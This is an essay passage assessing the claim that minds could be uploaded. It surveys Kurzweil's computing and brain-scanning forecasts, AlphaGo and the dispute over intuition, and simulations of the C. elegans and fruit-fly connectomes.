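The sixteen-month doubling time in the last row comes from Kurzweil's 2024 book, and the ranges run from the low-precision figure to the 32-bit one. He writes that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out. That is a huge improvement, but his formula implied about 220,000 times by 2023. More importantly, the doubling time should keep shrinking under his law, but it lengthened from "about every year" in the 2005 book to sixteen months in the 2024 one. At this rate, needing 1,000 times more computing than expected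 would add thirteen years, not eight.

Someone with a large budget can already buy the computing speed that Kurzweil thinks uploading a person requires. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI training uses. Together they can do about 10^20 operations per second, ten times Kurzweil's figure. Their fast memory holds only about a sixteenth of what he thinks an upload needs, but slower disks could store the rest. xAI still couldn't run anybody's mind on these chips, because nobody can supply the data for an upload.

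### Nanobots, the cloud and the backup

In 2005 Kurzweil planned to get the data with nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, scan the neurons from close by, and send the results by radio to each other and to outside computers. Tightly packed cells line these capillaries and keep most substances out of the brain. To slip between them, a robot would have to be under about 20 nanometres wide, too small to hold useful machinery. He therefore suggested, among other methods, that the robot stay in the bloodstream and push a very thin arm through the capillary wall. Capillaries run so close to almost every neuron that an arm about 0.05 millimetres long could reach it.

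He expected this technology by the late 2020s and called the end of the 2030s a "conservative projection for successful uploading". Unlike Sandberg and Bostrom, he doubted that anyone could copy a brain in practice without first understanding it, because they would need to know which details matter. An upload would count as successful if a judge could not tell it from the original. This is a Turing test for one individual, and like Moravec's button it checks only outputs.

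Kurzweil prefers gradual change over sudden copying. He expects people to add nonbiological parts to their brains, first for routine jobs such as processing sensations and later for reasoning, until the added parts do nearly all the thinking. "There will be no 'old Ray' and 'new Ray,'" he writes, only a more capable Ray. This is his answer to the problem of identity, and it is close to Chalmers's case for gradual uploading.

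In later versions, the added parts are in the cloud, meaning remote data centres. Kurzweil told Fortune, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), that the connection would be by WiFi, and complained that information stored biologically has no backup. In 2024, according to NAB Amplify, he said that a cloud has the advantage of being "completely backed up", and that fast enough links to the brain would exist by the 2030s. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that nanobots will copy the memories and personality of a living person in the early 2040s. His planned replica of his father is a separate project that uses his father's papers, not his father's brain. He also expects people to live long enough to see this. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes his forecast that in the early 2030s medicine will start to give back each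 year of life lost to ageing.

Kurzweil has moved his forecast for nanobots from the 2020s to the 2030s, and for copying a mind from the late 2030s to the early 2040s, but he has kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity. On both schedules people can copy a mind before the Singularity, whereas in the popular claim they do it afterwards. Journalists probably helped to confuse the order. When Kurzweil spoke at a 2013 congress about machines surpassing human brainpower by 2045, Live Science ran the story under the headline *The Singularity Is Near: Mind Uploading by 2045?*.

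The cloud also doesn't remove the need for a scan, because a data centre can back up only what is already in it. A woman's memory of her childhood kitchen stays in her neurons until some instrument reads it out. Kurzweil can reply that the biological part of her mind will eventually be too small a share to matter. But most people who hope to download themselves don't have in mind a successor that lacks their childhood memories, however intelligent it is.

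### From better computers to better brain scans

The downloading claim therefore depends on the inference that because AI and computing are improving exponentially, brain scanning will too, and soon enough. If that inference fails, Kurzweil's forecasts about computers could all be right until 2045, and still nobody would be able to upload a mind.

In 2005 Kurzweil presented the exponential improvement of brain scanning as a measured trend, with resolution doubling every year. For scanners outside the skull, he measured resolution by volume, so each doubling halves the volume of the smallest block of tissue that a scanner can distinguish. Ordinary scanners then resolved blocks about a millimetre across. Twenty-one doublings, from 2005 to 2026, would make the block two million times smaller by volume, or about eight thousandths of a millimetre across, roughly the size of a small neuron's body.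 In 2024 French researchers published images from the most powerful MRI scanner yet used on people. Its blocks measured 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre, 25 times smaller by volume than those of ordinary scanners in 2005, which is fewer than five doublings in about two decades.

Kurzweil's evidence that brain scanning behaves like computing was a trend that didn't continue. Chips became cheaper largely because engineers could make transistors smaller. A scanner has to detect a very weak signal through the bone of a living head that is never perfectly still, and shrinking its electronics doesn't make that signal stronger. This doesn't refute Kurzweil's inference, because he expected the finest detail to come from nanobots rather than scanners outside the skull.

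DNA sequencing is the best precedent for Kurzweil's forecasts. He recalls that in 1990, biochemists who had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. The project finished on time, and the cost of sequencing a person's genome has since fallen by about 99.997 percent. So a technology for reading living matter can improve as fast as computing or faster. However, everyone knew from the start that a finished genome would be a sequence of four chemical letters, while there is no agreement on what a complete scan of a brain would need to record.

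Other technologies didn't follow the pattern. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* complains that Kurzweil picked examples that fit his law and left out the many that broke it. Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, shares Kurzweil's ethics but not his "technological optimism". In BioEdge's *Mind the gap*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller says that no one has a realistic estimate of how long it will take to map connections on the scale of a whole brain.

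*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, gives a general reason for pessimism, which it calls the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step in understanding takes more work. Faster computers don't solve this problem, because progress is limited by scientists' understanding.

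Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen thought, since the genome that specifies it is small. Without its repetitions, the genome comes to about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. The brain is much larger than its instructions because it repeats the same patterns. He also pointed out that software improves as well as hardware. On one standard planning problem, algorithms had become 43,000 times faster in fifteen years, while processors had become 1,000 times faster.

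The genome argument is a fair reason to think that general principles of intelligence might be simple, but it doesn't help with uploading. Identical twins start with the same genome and form different memories from what happens to them afterwards. Kurzweil's own estimate for one person's mind is 10^18 bits, over two billion times his estimate for the compressed genome. Allen's complexity brake may have mattered less for AI than he expected, since engineers built language models without a theory of the brain. But Kurzweil himself says that somebody has to understand a particular brain before it can be copied.

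### His record

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts were accurate. In a 1990 book he said that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2005 he said that a supercomputer would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the next decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book. In 2010 he graded them himself, calling 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning that they came true a year or two late, for a score of 86 percent. In 2012 Alex Knapp of Forbes checked the twelve forecasts in the book's summary for 2009 and found one correct, four partly correct and seven wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the whole set, and they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true.

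Kurzweil and outside graders judged his forecasts for 2009 partly by different standards. Kurzweil tended to count a forecast as correct if somebody was selling the technology by then, while outside graders asked whether people used it as he had described. For example, he forecast that people would produce most of their text by dictating to a computer. By 2009 a person could dictate a letter that way, but hardly anyone did. The outside graders' stricter standard seems right, since he wrote about what life would be like.

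The forecasts for 2019 did worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, his volunteers judged more than half of these forecasts plainly false. Book Excerptise reprints the book's blurb, which has computers passing the brain's memory and computing capacity by 2020. In the text, Kurzweil said that a $4,000 machine would do this in 2019, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 would have bought about five of Nvidia's best consumer graphics cards that year, which together were about 300 times too slow. He also expected people to routinely use displays in their glasses and contact lenses.

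Kurzweil's forecasts about brains are the ones that matter for downloading, and they are behind schedule. In 2005 he wrote that "within two decades" scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works. By 2025, complete maps of a brain's connections existed only for small animals. He also expected nanobots to be scanning living brains by the end of the 2020s, but no such device exists as of October 2026. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, puts 1,024 electrodes into a patient's brain, or one for every 84 million neurons.

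The 2029 forecast may well come true. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program, and the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil also has a bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Its rules are much harder and include two-hour interviews, but a current model might have a chance even under those rules.

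In 2005, Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain, learn how it works and build a machine on the same principles. If that machine passed the Turing test and won him the bet, it would confirm that they understood the brain well enough to know what an upload must capture. Engineers instead trained today's chatbots on enormous amounts of text, without scanning brains. If one of these programs passes in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but neuroscientists will still not know which details of a brain they need to copy.

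## AlphaGo and whether intuition can be computed

Step 3 claims that a mind is a process a computer can run. This is least obvious for intuition, because people with good intuition usually can't explain how they reach their judgments. For example, experienced nurses who care for premature babies sometimes see that a baby has an infection before blood tests show it, but struggle to say what they noticed.

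The popular claim depends on this kind of judgement being pattern recognition, which a machine could perform as well as a nurse. It also depends on a particular nurse's intuition being stored in her brain in a form that some instrument could read out. A machine would match her intuition if its judgements were as good as hers, whatever method it used. To copy her intuition, it would have to make the same judgements she does, including her mistakes, by running the processes that produce them. Step 3 covers matching, but copying also requires steps 4 and 5.

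### The dispute about skill that nobody can put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few of us could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. He also gave the example of a cyclist, who steers into a curve when the bicycle starts to tip over. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't calculate this, and learning the formula doesn't teach anyone to ride.

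This was a problem for programmers who hoped to build expert machines by asking experts for their rules. It also limits software that imitates a person from her own words, since her words leave out whatever she can't express. But the skill may still be in her neurons, and an instrument might be able to read it there even if she can't describe it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the strongest case that intuition can't be computed, beginning with a 1965 report for RAND and his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that beginners follow rules, while experts see what the situation calls for and act without them. He and his brother Stuart tested this by asking Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums left him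 almost no attention for analysis.

Dreyfus also thought that expertise depends on having a body and being in a situation. Any room contains endless facts, and a person notices the few that matter because she is tired, hungry, or late. A programmer who tries to list the relevant facts in advance needs rules for deciding when each one is relevant, and then more rules for applying those rules.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In 1973 he and William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put back about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. The master's advantage was a large store of familiar patterns, each of which brought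 a plausible move to mind.

Simon and Dreyfus agreed that experts rely on recognition rather than reasoning. They disagreed about whether a computer could do the same, and Dreyfus's evidence doesn't show that it couldn't. Kaplan wasn't consulting rules, but a machine could follow exact rules of arithmetic, none of them about chess, and still arrive at his moves. Dreyfus later accepted that much of his criticism of programs built from explicit rules didn't apply to neural networks, which learn from examples. But he doubted that they would see the same similarities between situations as people do unless they had human needs and a human body.

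Intuition can also be worthless. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, set out to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt feedback. Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. They add that an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide, since people feel just as sure when the conditions aren't met.

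Go meets both conditions perfectly. The rules never change, and every game ends with a winner.

### Why Go seemed to need intuition

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, ways to play. The same estimate for chess, with 35 choices and 80 moves, is about 10^123.

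Go's size was only part of the problem, since chess is also too large to search completely. A chess program can look several moves ahead and then judge the position roughly by counting pieces. In Go every stone is worth the same, and what matters is which groups will survive, so programs couldn't tell who was winning, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*. Strong players could tell, and talked about "influence" and good "shape". In 1993 Vinge still imagined teams in which a person supplied the intuition and a computer supplied the computing power.

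In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way around the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and favours the moves that win most often. Programs using it reached strong amateur level, but they needed a four-stone head start to beat leading professionals. SMARTmania reports that in 2014 Coulom guessed a win without a head start might take another ten years, but it took about a year and a half.

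### How AlphaGo divides the work

AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google owns. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system with separate parts for suggesting moves, judging positions and looking ahead.

The policy network suggests moves by taking the board as input, much like a small photograph, and giving every legal move a probability. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time. They then had a second version play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. This version did not look ahead, yet it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong free program that ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

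The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given board position. The team first trained one on complete human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share a winner. So they had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and took one position from each.

The search combines the networks. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network assigned to the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries natural-looking moves early, but keeps favoring them only if they produce good results. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's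 estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. After the simulations, it plays the move that the search tried most often.

The P in this formula came from the first policy network, which imitated people, although the self-trained version was the better player. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

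In Simon's terms, the two networks do the recognising and the search does the deliberate calculation. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, examining thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. A commentator on the games told Scientific American that from the moves "you couldn’t tell who was the human and who was the computer".

### Move 37

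In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where almost all the commentators thought no human would have played. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and lost the game. He had previously thought that AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but afterwards he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

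AlphaGo calculated probabilities, and the engineers could look up the one for this move. AlphaGo played it despite estimating only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this number comes from the policy network trained on human games.

The formula for the bonus shows how that could happen. Suppose the policy network gives an obvious move a probability of 0.3 and the strange one 0.0001. After the search has tried the obvious move 2,999 times, its bonus is proportional to 0.3/3,000, or 0.0001, the same as that of the untried strange move. If the obvious move's results are no better than average, the search now tries the strange one. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the strange move must have had a very high Q to become the most visited.

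The move is good evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond the people it had learned from. It's less clear that intuition produced it, since the part of the program most like a player's first instinct gave it a low probability. But the search chose the move largely because the value network rated it highly, and the value network also works by recognising patterns. The program doesn't divide neatly into intuition and calculation, and perhaps Lee's thinking doesn't either.

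The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual a move is, not how good it is, and most moves that no expert would play are terrible. In the fourth game Lee found a brilliant move of his own, move 78, which AlphaGo's model of human play had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he won.

Fan Hui, who had advised DeepMind after losing to AlphaGo, told Google Arts & Culture that the program's decisions were "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". That was an exaggeration in 2016, when AlphaGo's search still began with the moves that human players would consider, but it was true of the program's successor.

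### Learning without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. A single network gives both the move probabilities, p, and the estimated result, v. Before each move, a search of 1,600 simulations uses the network to work out better probabilities, π. At the end of the game there is a winner, z, recorded as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the error

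(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly, and the second is small when its move probabilities before the search match those the search produced. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

In effect, the network learns to recognize immediately what it previously needed a search to find. Dreyfus thought people become experts in a similar way, first working things out and later just seeing them. AlphaGo Zero trained this way for three days, over 4.9 million games, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

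After a longer training run of forty days, the team measured how well AlphaGo Zero played by recognition alone. With search, its rating was 5,185. Without search, it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability, which is the nearest machine equivalent of Kaplan playing chess while he added numbers. Its rating was then 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, which did use search.

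The experiment that matters most for downloading compared AlphaGo Zero with an identical network trained to predict the moves in human games. That network became better than AlphaGo Zero's at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first day of training. Skill and resemblance to human players are therefore separate, and a program can gain one without the other.

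AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then later played new ones more often. But it learned ladders late, whereas human beginners learn these long zigzag captures in their first lessons.

No player's intuition went into AlphaGo Zero, so its success can't be evidence that anyone could get Lee Sedol's intuition out of his head. Even the original AlphaGo learned from many anonymous players rather than from one. Chess researchers have since trained networks on a single player's games, and these predict that player's moves better than a general model does. But they still work from the player's moves, and would have to extrapolate to kinds of positions the player had never reached.

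An engineer could easily copy AlphaGo to another machine by duplicating the file that holds its weights, without understanding why any weight has the value it does. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that copying a brain would work the same way, requiring a full inventory of its parts but no theory of the whole. Engineers have that inventory for AlphaGo because they built the machine that stores it. But nobody knows for certain which features of Lee's synapses and cells hold his skill, and no instrument can record all the candidates.

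### Passing the skill back to people

If some of a machine's intuition is new, people might be able to learn it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess with a program called AlphaZero. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack. The researchers searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and another network could learn it from example positions.

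Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The test had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, the grandmasters got examples rather than explanations, and Polanyi thought skills pass from master to apprentice in that way.

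Go professionals have been doing this on a larger scale for ten years. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, by two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. In the second game he played more than fifty moves of an opening from a family that AI had introduced, without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang as saying that without a decade of training with AI even three stones would have been hard. Shin considers an even game unwinnable at present, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports.

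Shin plays so much like a computer that his nickname is "Shin-telligence". He acquired a skill similar to the network's by studying its results, without having the network copied into his brain. His skill is his own and is weaker than the program's.

### Mathematical insight

Someone who believes humans have a special kind of insight could dismiss Go as a closed game and point to mathematics instead. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves minds are not machines, and Penrose developed the argument from 1989 on.

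A machine that proves theorems amounts to a formal system, F, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. Gödel showed how to construct, for any F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that in effect states that F cannot prove G. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas concluded that because a mathematician can see that G is true but the machine can't prove it, she is not that machine, and that the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

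The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made before Lucas published, is that she has seen only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she must know that F is consistent. If F were a description of her own brain's reasoning, it would be immensely long, and she would have no way of checking. Mathematicians are sometimes wrong even about short systems. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them.

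Penrose answers that he means ideal mathematicians, who correct their mistakes and rely only on what they can see to be beyond doubt. But no brain meets that ideal, so the argument no longer shows that actual brains do anything a computer can't. Most logicians reject the argument.

Recent results make it harder to believe that computers can't match mathematical insight. AlphaProof, which Dean counts among AlphaGo's descendants, searches for proofs in a language that a computer can check. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, although it needed up to three days. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic test scores them, tackled more than fifty open problems and improved on the best known answer in about a fifth of them. One was to find how many non-overlapping spheres can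 touch another of the same size in eleven dimensions, where AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported one of the first cases of AI solving an open problem of Paul Erdős's, number 728, more or less on its own, after some feedback on an earlier attempt.

These results don't directly contradict Lucas, who claimed only that any given machine must miss some truth that a mind can see. But a machine can do a great deal of mathematics without being able to prove its own consistency, and people can't prove theirs either.

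### What is left of Dreyfus's case

Dreyfus was right that engineers wouldn't reach expert intuition by writing down experts' rules. DeepMind succeeded by letting networks learn instead. But Dreyfus was too pessimistic about what a computer could do once it learned from experience, at least when it can practice many times and get clear feedback.

His doubt about whether networks see the same similarities as people has held up better, even in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Its main trick was to let KataGo's stones form a ring and then surround them. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late, which an ordinary amateur wouldn't do. The attacking program was so poor at normal Go that amateurs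 could beat it. One strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help during play.

The weakness was hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried training KataGo on such positions, repeating the cycle of attack and defence, and changing the type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, usually with another version of the ring. A person who understands that a surrounded group is in danger applies that idea to groups of any shape. KataGo's network had apparently learned something different that gives the same answer in almost every normal game.

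Dreyfus's point about relevance also still holds in part. In Go, everything relevant is on the board, but a doctor has to decide which facts matter and how much each should change her mind. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) gave language models a standard test of this skill, which compares their judgments of how far a new finding should shift a diagnosis or a plan with those of experienced doctors. The models did about as well as medical students but worse than senior trainees and specialists, and they were overconfident, too often treating a finding as decisive. Newer models may do better, but feedback in medicine is often slow and ambiguous, so under Kahneman and Klein's conditions we would expect any learner to have trouble here, with or without a body.

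Language models have picked up a good deal of common sense from text alone, so the body matters less for matching human intuition than Dreyfus thought. It matters more when the goal is to copy a particular person's intuition. A pianist's feel for a difficult passage is adapted to the span of her hands and the speed of her fingers. A scan of every synapse in her brain would not record the hands themselves, so her copy would need either a model of them or a long time to learn new ones.

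## The worm and the fruit fly as tests of running a mapped brain

Nobody can map a human brain yet, but biologists have mapped the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, and several groups have tried to run the maps on a computer. Their results are the best evidence so far on steps 4 and 5, the claims that an instrument can read the relevant details out of a brain and that a computer can run them faithfully.

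### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. Almost every worm has the same neurons in the same places. John White and his colleagues spent fifteen years mapping them, tracing them by hand with coloured pens on printed electron microscope images. Their map, published in 1986, shows about 5,000 synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells. It combines slices from five animals, so it doesn't describe any one worm.

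Researchers in Hiroshima released one of the first working models in 2004, according to a 2025 history of these attempts in the online magazine Asterisk. The virtual worm responded to a poke on the head. Nobody had measured how strongly the real neurons act on each other, so the team used machine learning to find strengths that produced the right response. The model therefore showed that the worm's wiring could produce the response, but not that real worms produce it in the same way.

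OpenWorm, the best-known project, began with a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. He and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, gathered a scattered group of academics to build an open-source virtual worm, from the ion channels in its cells to its moving body. In 2013 The Atlantic asked in a headline whether the worm was the first sign of the Singularity.

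OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but the team had electrical measurements for only a few of its ion channels and estimated the rest from similar channels in other animals. Zanichelli and colleagues write that signals also run only from the worm's neurons to its body, so nothing the body does affects the neurons. According to Asterisk, the project made little progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole nervous system in the following decade because the data didn't exist.

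David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, tried to collect the data. His project, Nemaload, relied on optogenetics, a technique in which researchers alter an animal's genes so that light can switch chosen neurons on or off. He planned to switch neurons in living worms many thousands of times and record how the other neurons responded. Recordings alone can't show which neuron affects which. If neurons A and B always fire together and C fires just afterwards, a recording can't show whether A or B drives C, but you could switch off A and see whether C still fires.

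In 2011 Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. He abandoned Nemaload in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025. The tools weren't ready, partly because a crawling worm bends and squashes its neurons, which makes them hard to track with a microscope. His forecast was wrong even though he had a complete wiring diagram of one of the simplest nervous systems known, so forecasts of when someone will emulate a human brain deserve at least as much caution.

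### What the worm's map leaves out

Like any connectome, the worm's map omits the electrical properties of its synapses and neurons. The most accurate way to measure them is patch clamping, in which a researcher presses a fine glass electrode against a single cell. According to Asterisk, the practical limit is about three neurons at once. In worms, patch clamping also requires cutting through the outer layer and holding the animal still, so the worm can't behave normally during the measurement.

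The worm's neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Its genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on any cell with a matching receptor, including cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues activated neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs in the worm's head. Because of this signalling outside synapses, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring diagram predicted. In this direct test, then, a map of the worm's connections was not enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that a full inventory of parts would be enough could still be true, but the inventory has to include more than synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

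Researchers also can't yet record the worm's whole nervous system at work. The best recordings cover about 150 neurons in the head, roughly half the total, for sixteen minutes per worm at fewer than two images a second. A model could fit those neurons well and still be wrong about the rest.

Combining data from many worms helps, but even genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections. Nobody knows how much these differences matter to the worm. If they matter a lot, a model based on an average of many worms would lose details that an upload of one worm would have to keep.

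### What the best worm models do

The most complete model is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, and divides each neuron into pieces less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. Its body has 96 muscles and moves through a simulated fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. As it moves, the concentration it senses changes, which changes its neurons' activity and so its next movement. OpenWorm's model doesn't include this feedback.

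Zhao's team checked five of the model neurons against patch-clamp recordings and filled in the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then used a computer search to set the strengths of the synapses so that the neurons' activity matched recordings from real worms. Because the model was fitted to those recordings, its close match to them doesn't count as a successful prediction. When the team deleted all the synapses or gap junctions from the model, the simulated worm could no longer move forward properly, so the connections at least affect its behavior.

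Quilee Simeon and his colleagues did not use the wiring. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's next activity from its past activity. The predictions stay accurate for up to about twenty seconds. Errors shrink steadily with more data. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

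### The fruit fly's brain

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The brain has 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has, and about 50 million synapses. Correcting the tracing software's mistakes took 33 person-years. Fruit flies learn, fight, court and navigate, so their map is a much more interesting test than the worm's.

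Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model. They had no measurements of most neurons' electrical properties, so they gave every neuron the same ones. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage, v, reaches −45. When another neuron fires, it adds w to the neuron's input, g. The two quantities then change according to

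dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5,

with time in milliseconds. The input fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to its resting level. Neuroscientists call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

The map supplies w, the number of synapses from one neuron to the other multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. It is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software guessed which neurons excite and which inhibit from how their synapses look in the images, which gives clues about the transmitter they use. With these values, a single spike through n excitatory synapses raises the voltage by at most about 0.043n millivolts. A single spike would need about 160 synapses to raise the voltage by the 7 millivolts needed to reach the threshold, so neurons with weaker connections fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

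The 0.275 is the only number Shiu and colleagues tuned. They chose it so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. This means the model's basic response to sugar is partly built in, so its other predictions are a better test.

### Checking the model in live flies

To test the model, the team bred flies with light-sensitive channels in one type of neuron, stuck them to a glass slide with nail polish, and shone a red laser on them. They watched for five seconds to see whether each fly extended its feeding tube, the proboscis. They tested 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, using ten flies for each. The model predicted that 11 types would raise the base of the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not raise it, 4 did.

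That is 95 percent accuracy, but always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87 percent, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. More impressively, the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, though researchers had thought they attracted flies to mildly salty food. The predicted effect would stop a fly from eating a weak sugar solution but not a strong one. Both predictions held in live flies.

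The model also did well on grooming, which flies do when something disturbs their antennae. When Shiu and colleagues activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the model, the activity spread to all four types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to one of the four types, with 103 and 78 synapses, so someone looking only at the map would expect both to activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The likely reason is that the second group also activates inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, although nobody has tested this in a fly.

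Sugar activated MN9 every time in the model with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 versions in which the team had randomly shuffled those strengths. Making all the synapses 30 percent stronger or weaker lowered the model's accuracy by only a few points. Much of the information therefore seems to be in the pattern of connections.

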